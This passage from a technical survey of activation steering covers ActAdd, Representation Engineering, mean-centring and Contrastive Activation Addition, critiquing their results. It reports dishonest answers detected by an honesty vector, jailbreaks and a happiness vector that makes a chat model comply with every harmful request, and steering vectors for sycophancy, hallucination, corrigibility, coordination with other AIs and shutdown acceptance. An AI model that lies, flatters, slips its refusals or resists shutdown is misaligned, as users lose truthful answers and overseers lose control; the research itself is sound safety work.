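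### Toxicity and sentiment in newer models

The revised paper tests ActAdd on two open models from Meta, OPT (6.7 billion weights) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). It uses the same contrast pair, "Love" and "Hate", both to keep the model from becoming toxic when it continues a text and to make it continue a negative text positively.

Steering reduced toxicity by 17 per cent in OPT and 5 per cent in LLaMA-3. Both reductions were statistically significant, but the second was small. Steering had a larger effect on sentiment, raising the share of continuations that a classifier counted as positive by 21 percentage points in OPT and 25 points in LLaMA-3.

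Steering reduced both fluency and relevance to the prompt, slightly on the toxicity task and more on the sentiment task. The authors regard part of this loss as unavoidable, because a cheerful continuation of an angry review is less natural than an angry one. Any method that succeeds at the task must therefore score somewhat lower on these measures.

ActAdd does not have the best result on the main measure for sentiment on OPT, although the abstract claims state-of-the-art results on both tasks. A competing method, PREADD-S, runs the model with and without an added instruction and scales the difference between the two sets of output scores. On the same OPT model, it turned negative texts positive at a rate of 0.624, against 0.564 for ActAdd, but its output was far less fluent. The authors argue that rival methods seem to do well on the main measure by sacrificing fluency and relevance.

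A user who wants readable text might well prefer ActAdd, so the point about the trade-off is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Both methods have a strength setting. To show that either method is better, one would have to vary this setting in both and compare their success at the same level of fluency.

### Where it failed

Adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting anything did not work. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk. You are the worst person I've ever met." Subtracting the activations for just a space improved the result, probably because the activations for any word contain a good deal of information unrelated to its meaning, such as its position at the start of a text. Subtraction removes what the two texts have in common, which a large coefficient would otherwise multiply.

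Small changes to the prompts could also make a vector much less effective. "Anger" minus "Calm" produced insults at a coefficient of 10, but " anger" minus "calm", in lower case and with a space before the first word, had little effect. The researchers measured the second vector and ruled out the possibility that it was too short. Slight rewordings of the Eiffel Tower pair also worked much less well, for reasons they could not identify.

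They also could not say in advance which coefficient would be too large. The anger vector worked at 2,000, but "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" made the model incoherent at 100, with output such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". They had no explanation for this, but one difference is that the anger vector covers two positions, while the wedding sentences differ at about six, which is most of the steered prompt.

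Other attempts did not produce the intended behavior. The researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and did not find one. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" made it write that "the 'appelle' is a mare". They also tried to give the model a rule, using a sentence about always following the word "goose" with a special scream. When the prompt mentioned geese, the model wrote gibberish about dying. By their own summary, they could make a model mention some of what a steering text contains, but could not make it follow a conditional instruction.

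One of the successes has a similar weakness. The activations for "I talk about people getting hurt" were subtracted from those for "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt", and the result was added while the model continued a story in which a rock flies towards a child. The unsteered model wrote that the rock hit him in the head, while the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about". The steered output is less violent, but it reads as though the model had picked up the prompt's wording rather than its aim of not describing injuries.

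Five of the examples also appear in the paper with Llama-13B, a model from 2023.

| Contrast pair | GPT-2-XL | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| "Intent to praise" and "Intent to hurt" | Praises the reader | Praises the reader |
| "Love" and "Hate" | Affectionate | Affectionate |
| "Anger" and "Calm" | Insults | "a very lucky person" |
| Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France | Sends tourists to the Vatican | Sends tourists to Paris |
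| Never talking and talking about people getting hurt | The rock "was never talked about" | The rock hits the boy |

Three of the five examples did not replicate on Llama, though the paper describes the results as the same qualitative effect with some notable failures. The table of Llama results uses the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, even though the two models differ in depth and width. Some of the failed examples might have worked with new settings, which would mean that settings do not carry over between models. The main wedding tests went better when repeated on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and gave a similarly targeted effect.

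### How the examples were chosen

Turner and colleagues disclose how they selected their examples. For each showcase example, they generated three completions with steering and three without, then printed the pair they found most compelling. They had picked twelve vectors that each seemed to show something distinct, but left one out because its first three completions were unimpressive. The completion that opens the forum post, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", was the best of thirty. They wanted a striking example without swearing, and say that three completions would have been enough if they had allowed swearing.

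The printed examples thus make steering look more reliable than it was. Of the steered completions about the Eiffel Tower, one directed tourists to the Vatican, one to Florence and one to the French Quarter of New Orleans. All three are wrong, and none clearly places the tower in Rome.

The researchers fixed the sampling settings before they began, and later confirmed that the results held with other random seeds. They also asked Peli Grietzer, a collaborator on the maze project, to find good settings for the unsteered model without knowing theirs. He chose different settings, and all the examples worked with those too. These checks show that the chosen vectors have a real effect, but not how often a new contrast pair would work, because the paper doesn't report how many pairs the researchers tried and dropped.

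### The claim about what prompts cannot reach

The revised abstract opens with a stronger claim, that prompting and fine-tuning "do not fully elicit a model's capabilities" and that activation engineering can narrow the gap. The argument starts from the fact that adding vectors can reach every state that a prompt can, and many others, because prompting is a special case of activation addition. For example, no prompt contains three times the word "wedding" minus three times a space, added to the word "I", and probably no text would produce the activations of a steered model.

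That is true, but it does not show that the additional states are useful. Most of them are noise, as the keyboard-mashing vector shows. To support the claim, the paper would need examples of a capability or behaviour that steering brings out and a well-written prompt does not, and it has none. Its only direct comparison with prompting uses the single word "weddings" as the prompt. The authors also note that GPT-2-XL is too weak for any test of reasoning.

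Turner gives a further reason to expect such examples. On his view, a trained network has several goals, and the context determines which of them is active at a given moment. The weights store all the goals, while the activations record which one is in play, much as they record what the text is about. Changing the activations should therefore switch goals more directly than fine-tuning, which might only teach the model to write nice-sounding words. He lists what would have to be true for a "be helpful" vector to work:

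- The weights already contain the machinery for being helpful.
- Some direction in activation space engages that machinery without disturbing much else.
- There is a contrast pair whose activations differ mainly along that direction.

The first condition means that steering cannot replace training, even on the most hopeful view. Turner thinks the second is probably true and expects the main difficulty to be finding a pair that meets the third. His best evidence is the maze agent, because subtracting a vector changed where it went. However, a maze-solving network has far fewer possible goals than a language model.

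Tristan Hume, who commented on the work, proposed a more direct test of the claim. Researchers would instruct a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, check that users cannot persuade it to reveal the secret, and then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes it do so. Turner estimated a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could do this within eight months. Success would show that steering can override a prompt, which is a more interesting result than making a model talk more about weddings. It would not show whether steering can draw out an ability that no prompt can.

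### What "without optimisation" covers

ActAdd doesn't use gradient descent, and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough for the experiments. It also slows generation only slightly. The researchers measured how much longer a forward pass took when it included computing and adding the vector, using models with 124 million to 2.7 billion weights. The percentage increase stayed about the same across the OPT models and fell as the GPT models got larger.

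Activation addition still required a lot of searching. The researchers chose the words of each contrast pair by hand, and their failures show how much the wording, capitalization and even a leading space can matter. Trying every whole number in their usual ranges of coefficients and layers would mean testing 18 × 19 = 342 settings for a single contrast pair, but they could often reuse a setting for similar pairs. "Love" minus "Hate" worked best at layer 6, while the more abstract vector for conspiracy theories, made from "Bush did 9/11 because", worked better at layer 23.

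For the showcase examples, a person read the output and decided whether it looked right. The authors found most of their pairs within minutes, and several of the striking results came in the first hour. But the hour spent on French produced nothing, and the authors acknowledge that they don't have complete statistics on their search for settings. Comparing ActAdd's two forward passes with the hundreds of gradient steps in an earlier method therefore understates the work needed to produce a new behaviour, because it leaves out the attempts before the final pair.

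Even so, the two kinds of search differ in how much freedom they have. A gradient search over a steering vector for GPT-2-XL can adjust 1,600 numbers separately until the model produces the desired text, and it might produce that text through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A person who tries out layers and coefficients adjusts two numbers and a few words, and the rest of the vector comes from the model's activations. That leaves little room to build the desired output into the vector. So when "Love" minus "Hate" makes GPT-2-XL more affectionate on an unrelated prompt, the most natural explanation is that the model already had a direction for something like affection and that its later layers use it.

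## Representation engineering: reading a concept and then controlling it

The evidence that GPT-2-XL had a direction for affection was the more affectionate text it produced when steered with ActAdd. In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed looking for such directions in the activations before steering the model. They divided the work into reading, which means finding a direction that tracks a concept such as honesty, and control, which means changing the model's internal state to alter its behaviour. They argued that control also tests whether the model uses the direction found by reading.

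Zou and colleagues contrast their "top-down" approach with circuit analysis, or mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through individual neurons and the connections between them. The distinction comes from cognitive neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought through circuits of neurons and another through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They follow the second tradition and treat such patterns, which they call representations, as the unit of analysis. They point out that one could in principle understand a computer program from its assembly code, but that this is rarely the useful level at which to study it.

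They also argue that circuits cannot be the full explanation because networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weak because a network with backup circuits would also keep working. Their practical argument is stronger. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work, while reading a direction takes at most a few hundred short texts.

Representation engineering differs less from activation engineering. Zou and colleagues want to learn from reading a model's representations as well as steer it, and one of their methods trains new weights. The distinction has since become less clear. Wehner and colleagues use "representation engineering" for any method that manipulates a model's representations to control its behaviour, including methods that change the weights.

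### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues call their reading method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). They give the model texts that bring out the concept, record its activations, and fit a direction to them. The Center for AI Safety compares LAT to an MRI scan, which shows which parts of the brain are active during a task, in its summary *Representation Engineering*.

The researchers put each text into a template. The template for truthfulness, for example, starts with an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, then gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". In a test on utility (how good a situation is for the person in it), accuracy fell sharply when they gave the model the scenarios without the template.

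Zou and colleagues use a different template for functions, their term for things the model does, such as lying or seeking power. They run the model on the same text twice, once with a prompt that calls for the behaviour and once with a reference prompt. For honesty, the text is a true statement, and one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person while the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one.

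For concepts, Representation Engineering records the activation at the last token by default, where the model is about to state the amount of the concept. For functions, it records one at every token of the response, on the reasoning that the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout. Concepts can also be read at the concept word itself. One test compared these two positions by adding a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt. A 13-billion-weight model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 49.7 to 37.8 per cent with readings from the last token, but stayed at 50.6 per cent with readings from "ful", the middle token of "truthfulness".

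The final step takes differences between pairs of activations and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For differences d_1, …, d_n with average d̄, the first principal component is the unit vector w that maximizes

Σ (w · (d_i − d̄))²

This w is the reading vector, and its dot product with a new text's activation gives the text's score. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough to compute w, using standard linear algebra without gradient descent.

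### Why the signs alternate

PCA starts by centring the data, which means subtracting the average from every point. If every point is a difference taken as "honest minus dishonest", the average contains the concept the differences share, so centring removes it.

Zou and colleagues therefore multiply every other difference by −1 when they read a function. Suppose two differences are (4, 1) and (4, −1). Both have a horizontal part of 4, and they differ only in the small vertical part.

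| | Differences | Average | After centring | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs left alone | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | Vertical |
| Second sign flipped | (4, 1) and (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) and (−4, 0) | Horizontal |

The flip makes PCA return the direction the two pairs share instead of the direction in which they disagree. For concepts, the researchers usually pair texts at random without labels, so the first text sometimes has more of the concept than the second and sometimes less. The differences already point both ways, so the researchers don't need to flip any.

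PCA does not determine the sign of the direction it finds. In the flipped example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) fit equally well, so Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to establish which one means "more honest". They call LAT unsupervised because the direction itself comes from unlabelled data, but a usable reading vector needs a few labels.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, criticise the use of PCA because, if all the differences are identical, nothing varies and the first principal component is undefined. But they describe the method without the sign flips. With the flips, identical differences v become a mixture of v and −v, and PCA returns v or −v.

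Their broader objection, which still applies after the correction, is that the direction of greatest variation may not represent the concept. For example, the four differences (1, 4), (1, 4), (1, −4) and (1, −4) all have a horizontal component of 1. Flipping every other one gives (1, 4), (−1, −4), (1, −4) and (−1, 4). These average to zero, so centring changes nothing, and they spread four times as far vertically as horizontally. PCA therefore returns the vertical axis, although the average of the original differences is (1, 0).

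*Two bugs in repeng* describes a case in repeng, a software library for making steering vectors. A developer subtracted the activations on a list of unrelated prompts from those on one prompt about oceans, then ran PCA without alternating the signs of the differences. The resulting vector had nothing to do with oceans and instead matched the main direction of variation among the unrelated prompts, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer.

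Zou and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. A small fraction of their runs on question-answering tests scored much lower than average, which they attributed to random samples whose texts happened to share superficial features. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a critique of how the work was received, argues that LAT's unlabelled datasets are in practice similar to labelled ones. Someone has to build a dataset that varies mainly in the intended concept, and if it varies mainly in something else, LAT finds that instead.

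### Reading truthfulness

The main reading test uses MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, each question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Standard scoring takes the answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Zou and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on LLaMA-2-Chat models of three sizes. In one, they asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". In the other, they ignored the model's output and picked the answer whose activation scored highest on a truthfulness reading vector.

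The reading vectors came from three sets of texts: 50 science questions from another test, five examples generated by a LLaMA model, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for the reading vectors, the range across the three sets.

| Model size (weights) | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
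| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |
| Average | 32.3 | 47.2 | 56.8 to 60.7 |

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which says what it believes. They conclude that the models they tested often know the right answer and are dishonest when they don't give it.

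The results support the claim about knowledge better than the claim about dishonesty. Asking the largest model to rate the answers, without changing its activations, nearly doubled its score compared with standard scoring. Standard scoring measures how probable a text is, and a popular misconception can be a very probable reply to a question that invites it. Reading the largest model's activations scored about 7 to 11 percentage points higher than asking it for ratings. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gain was at most 4 points, and with one set of texts, reading scored slightly lower than asking.

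TruthfulQA also has known weaknesses. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025; the name is Turner's online alias) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One such shortcut, picking the odd answer out, requires seeing all the options together, so it was not available to Zou and colleagues' method, which scored each answer separately. But single answers contain clues too, and the audit *judging by the cover* found that 25 per cent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of false ones. A vector made from science questions is unlikely to reflect that pattern, so the good results with that set are somewhat reassuring.

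The honesty vector, from the prompts about honest and dishonest people, was over 90 per cent accurate at telling held-out examples of the two apart. The researchers turned it into a lie detector by adding up its scores over 20 middle layers at each token. The detector responded both when a model lied about its exam grade and when the model only discussed whether a lie would "raise suspicion", so it seems to track the topic of lying as well as the act. The critique similarly distinguishes between a model representing that the text contains a lie and a model representing that it is about to tell one.

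### Three things to steer with

For control, Zou and colleagues first choose a "controller", the object that changes the model. The simplest is the reading vector, which they multiply by a coefficient and add to the activations. They suspect that using the same vector for every input limits its effect.

The contrast vector method computes a new vector for each input, whereas ActAdd uses the same vector for every input. The method runs the model on the user's question twice, once with "Give a truthful answer" in the prompt and once with "Give an untruthful answer". It subtracts the second set of activations from the first, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the activations in an ordinary run on the question.

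The researchers usually change several layers. Because a change at layer 8 alters what arrives at layer 11, a contrast vector computed beforehand for layer 11 no longer fits the activations there. They therefore change the earliest layer first, compute the contrast vector for the next one with that change in place, and continue upwards. The method still uses no gradient descent, but it needs more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

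Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves that computation into training. It uses low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute. Training keeps the original weight matrix W frozen and fits two thin matrices, A and B, so that the adapted matrix is W + BA.

1. Take an instruction x from a general dataset and run the frozen model on it. Call the activation at layer l h_l(x).
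2. Run the frozen model on the same instruction with the truthful prompt and with the untruthful prompt, and subtract to get the contrast vector c_l.
3. Set the target t_l = h_l(x) + α·c_l + β·v_l, where v_l is the reading vector.
4. Run the model with its adapters on x, without either prompt, and measure the distance between its activations and the targets over the tokens of the response.
5. Adjust the adapters by gradient descent to reduce that distance, and repeat.

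The adapters learn to imitate an activation addition. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so the targets used contrast vectors but not the reading vector. Training took 40 to 80 steps, with 16 examples per step. Afterwards the adapters can be merged into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed.

This is fine-tuning with an activation, instead of text, as the training target. It needs a backward pass through the language model, which ActAdd avoided, and a new training run for each behaviour. It also fits far more numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, an activation has 4,096 numbers, while rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of five layers have about 655,000 (2 × 8 × 4,096 × 2 × 5). With so much more to adjust, this method gives less control than ActAdd over what the vector contains.

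LoRRA also worked outside question answering. It made the 7-billion-parameter model less immoral and less power-seeking in text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its reward in the games hardly changed.

### Three ways to apply a vector

Besides the controller, the user chooses an "operator", the formula that combines it with an activation h. Leaving out coefficients, the paper uses three.

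- **Addition:** h' = h + v, or h − v to suppress the concept.
- **Sign-dependent addition:** h' = h + sign(h·v)·v, which pushes the activation further in whichever direction it already leans.
- **Projection:** h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)·v, which removes the part of the activation that lies along v.

With v = (1, 0), two activations on opposite sides of zero show the difference.

| Activation | Addition | Sign-dependent addition | Projection |
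|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−3, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−4, 2) | (0, 2) |

Sign-dependent addition is meant to strengthen a model's response to a concept without making the model detect that concept in every input. Zou and colleagues tried it on Vicuna-13B, a chat model, with a vector for harmful instructions. Plain addition could make every request look harmful to the model, whereas the sign-dependent version should make harmful requests look more harmful and harmless ones less so.

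The experiment used 500 instructions, half of them harmful, with and without jailbreaks (additions to a prompt that trick a model into complying). Under an automatically generated jailbreak, the unmodified model refused only 16 per cent of harmful requests. It refused 81 per cent with plain addition and 83 per cent with the sign-dependent version. With either version, it followed 92 per cent of harmless requests, down from 98. Under a hand-written jailbreak, it refused 78 per cent of harmful requests with plain addition and 84 per cent with the sign-dependent version. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the vector rather than the choice of version. Without a jailbreak, the share of harmless requests the model followed fell from 94 per cent to 86 per cent with plain addition and 88 per cent with the sign-dependent version.

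### Controlling honesty

In a separate experiment, the researchers returned to MC1 and standard scoring to test whether control would raise the probability of the true answers. They derived the reading vector from general instructions paired with the truthful and untruthful prompts, so that nothing from TruthfulQA could leak into it, and did not reuse the truthfulness vectors from the reading test. They also tested a variant of ActAdd that takes the difference between the last tokens of the two prompts, and found that it worked better than the original.

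| Method | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The contrast vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, the improvement highlighted in the paper's introduction. The elaborate reading procedure contributed much less, as the reading vector beat the ActAdd variant by only 0.4 points on the smaller model. LoRRA kept around two thirds of the contrast vector's gain and ran with almost no extra computation.

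The large gain thus came from comparing two prompts on the question being answered. The method resembles PREADD-S, an alternative to ActAdd, except that the contrast vector changes activations instead of output scores. Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its MC1 accuracy, though they give no figures. If so, the contrast vector amplifies an effect of the instruction that is too weak on its own to change how the model ranks the answers.

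*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* notes that there is no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on examples of the desired behaviour. Without one, the results cannot show that LoRRA or the vectors are better than the usual way to change a model. MC1 also scores answers that someone else wrote, so a higher score means that the model assigns relatively more probability to the true answers. Showing that it had become more truthful in conversation would require a test on its own replies.

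### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues set out four kinds of experiment for deciding what a direction has to do with a concept.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | In the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the direction | The activations carry information about the concept | Many experiments |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the direction | The direction influences behaviour | Many experiments |
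| Termination | Removes the direction | The model needs it | A comparison on utility |
| Recovery | Removes the concept entirely, then restores only the direction | The direction is enough | None |

In one of the better manipulation experiments, Zou and colleagues reduced how often LLaMA-2-13B recited memorised text. They made a vector from famous quotations and invented ones, and subtracted it while the model completed other famous quotations. The share it reproduced exactly fell from 89.3 to 47.6 per cent. Shuffling the vector's numbers lowered the share only to 85.4 per cent, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. With the original vector, the model's accuracy in giving the years of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent.

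Manipulation shows that a direction influences the model's behavior, but the influence can extend well beyond the concept. Adding a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B made it comply with all of 500 harmful requests, when it had complied with none before. Adding a sadness vector had no such effect.

The researchers compared directions for utility from five sources, using three of the four tests. They used pairs of scenarios, one better for the person than the other. For correlation, they checked how well each direction picked the better scenario. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios short, had the model continue each with the direction added and with it subtracted, and checked whether a sentiment classifier rated the continuation with the direction added as more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

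Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave the best reading accuracy, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed the text. A direction made from the words "Love" and "Hate", much as in ActAdd, did well at reading and steering, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA and a clustering method both had clear effects in all three tests, and a difference in means between labelled groups did best overall.

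This result is the paper's clearest support for testing more than correlation, because the method that read the concept best was among the worst at steering it. But it covers only one concept in one model, and the manipulation test uses positive sentiment as a stand-in for utility. The result also gives little reason to prefer LAT to a probe when the aim is only to read. The critique argues that an ordinary linear probe would probably detect lies about as well, though it might need more training data, and that being able to steer with a direction probably doesn't make it a much better detector.

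A recovery experiment would be harder than the other three. Projecting out one direction may leave other traces of the concept, so the researchers would first have to show that the model could no longer use the concept. They would then restore only the reading vector's part of each activation and measure how much of the lost performance came back. If most of it came back, the direction would contain nearly all the information about utility that the model uses in that task. The tests in the paper don't rule out that the direction carries only part of this information.

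## Averaging over many contrast pairs

ActAdd computes its steering vector from one contrast pair. The two texts nearly always differ in more than the intended property, for example in wording, length or topic, and subtraction keeps all of these differences. The usual remedy is the difference in means, which is the average activation on many texts with the property minus the average on many texts without it. When the texts come in pairs, this equals the average of the differences within each pair.

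### What an average removes

Suppose someone wants a politeness vector and writes four pairs of letters, one polite and one rude in each pair. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, which represent politeness, length and whether the letter ends with an exclamation mark. Each row shows the polite letter's activation minus the rude one's.

| | Politeness | Length | Exclamation mark |
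|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In pair 1, the difference in length is larger than the difference in politeness, so a vector from that pair alone would mostly represent length. Over four pairs, the differences in length nearly cancel because the polite letter is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. Every polite letter has an exclamation mark, so its effect on the vector would be just as strong after averaging a thousand such pairs. To cancel it, the writer would have to move the exclamation mark to the rude letter in half the pairs.

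More generally, each difference is m + e, where m is whatever all the pairs share, including any confound, and e is the accidental part. If the accidental parts are independent and have a typical length s, their average over n pairs has a typical length of s/√n. In a space with thousands of dimensions this remainder is close to a right angle to m, so the cosine between the averaged vector and m is roughly

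1 / √(1 + s²/(n‖m‖²))

If s is four times the length of m, the cosine is 0.24 for a single pair, 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150.

Measurements on Llama 2 7B Chat look similar. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs, for each of 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is. A high cosine similarity shows that the average has stabilised, but the resulting vector can still contain a confound.

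Using more pairs also seems to reduce the damage from steering. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered two Llama 3 models with a coefficient of 2 and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With a vector from one pair, the score fell by 31 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and 60 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model. With 89 pairs, the smaller model scored 4 per cent above its unsteered level and the larger one 8 per cent below. Most of the improvement came with the first five pairs.

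Part of this improvement may come from the vector getting shorter. Averaging removes some of the accidental part, and Hao and colleagues' formula does not rescale the result, so a coefficient of 2 changes the activations less with 89 pairs than with one. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that the averaged difference shrank as the number of examples grew. But with larger sets, the coefficient could be raised further before the text broke down, and steering worked better at the best setting, so the direction seems to improve too.

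Averaging cannot remove a confound that all the pairs share. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes one in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's mistakes mostly concern one label, a vector meant to capture better reasoning will also contain a preference for a label. Taking the first principal component instead of the mean did not solve the problem.

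### Mean-centring

A difference in means needs a second set of texts, and some properties have no obvious opposite. A fantasy story is an example. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed using general text, similar to what the model saw in training, as the second set:

v = μ_target − μ_general

Here μ_target is the mean activation on texts with the wanted property and μ_general the mean on general text. The subtraction matters because activations do not scatter evenly around zero. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as

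x = α·f + b + noise

where f is the direction for the property, α its strength in that text, and b a large offset common to all activations. Averaging over the target texts removes most of the noise but leaves α·f + b. The average over general text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves α·f.

Suppose activations average (10, 0, 0) on general text, (10, 1, 0) on fantasy stories and (10, 0, 1) on sports stories. The fantasy and sports averages have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so steering with either would have almost the same effect. Centring them by subtracting the general-text average gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

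Jorgensen and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens that best matched the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports at layer 29 of GPT-2-XL. Without centring, all three vectors gave the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

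The offset also helps explain why ActAdd worked only with a subtraction. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that the subtraction may have centred the vectors by removing the offset.

When GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, steering with a centred vector from texts that GPT-3.5 had written in a loving tone gave less toxic and more positive continuations than steering with "Love" minus "Hate". The centred vector also did better than the same vector without centring. A vector from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more cheerful, so the choice of target texts gave some control over side effects. The loving vector presumably also contained whatever distinguishes GPT-3.5's writing from general text, since there was no matched opposite to cancel it.

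The clearest numerical gain from centring was on function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. A simple way to get one is to average the activations on worked examples of the task. In GPT-J, adding such a vector at layer 15 gave 29.2 per cent accuracy over six tasks, and centring raised this to 45.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English to French. Centring did not help at every layer.

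### Contrastive Activation Addition

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses pairs of texts that differ in a single letter, whereas mean-centring works with loosely matched texts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, developed CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Later papers often cite the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after the conference version, which won an Outstanding Paper Award.

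Each pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the positive text is the question followed by "(A)" and the negative text is the same question followed by "(B)". The researchers record the activation at the answer letter in both texts and average the differences:

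v = (1/n) · Σ [a(question, letter for the behaviour) − a(question, letter against it)]

The two texts in each pair differ only in their last letter, A or B, so wording, length and topic cancel within the pair. The letter itself could still be a confound. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated into an A group and a B group, whatever the behaviour. This difference cancels in the average if the behaviour corresponds to A about as often as to B.

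A single letter can represent something like sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, because the model has already read the question and both answers by the time it processes the letter. When the researchers let Llama 2 continue after a given letter, it usually justified that answer, even when it would normally have disagreed with it.

To steer the model, they multiplied v by a coefficient and added it at every position after the user's prompt, including each token the model generated. When they tried every layer on the test questions, the effects were largest at layer 13 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-weight version. They also scaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length.

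The tests covered seven behaviours, each with 290 to 1,000 contrast pairs and 50 held-out questions. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour when the vector was added with a coefficient of 1. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | System prompt | Both |
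|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because the vector seems to point toward accepting shutdown. The positive system prompt tells the model that it is happy to be turned off, and in a published example, adding the vector makes the model accept being unplugged.

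The vector beat the system prompt on four behaviours and lost on three. Using both gave the highest score on five. For sycophancy and refusal, using both gave a lower score than the prompt alone. The prompts were short, such as "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good." The researchers tried several and acknowledge that better ones might have had a stronger effect.

Effects on free text varied more between behaviours. GPT-4 rated how strongly the smaller model's answers to open questions showed each behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. A coefficient of 1 raised the rating for preferring immediate reward from 1.65 to 4.38 and for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, but raised sycophancy only from 0.58 to 1.26 and left refusal at 4.62. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one such direction, although later work found that refusal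 spans several dimensions.

Most of the open-ended questions were held-out multiple-choice questions with the answer options removed, so they were close in content to the contrast pairs used to make the vectors. Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions meant to resemble what users might ask, and found that steering with CAA vectors had no clear benefit on average across nine behaviours. The vectors may therefore capture something narrower than the behaviours they are named after.

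### Fine-tuning on the same questions, and MMLU

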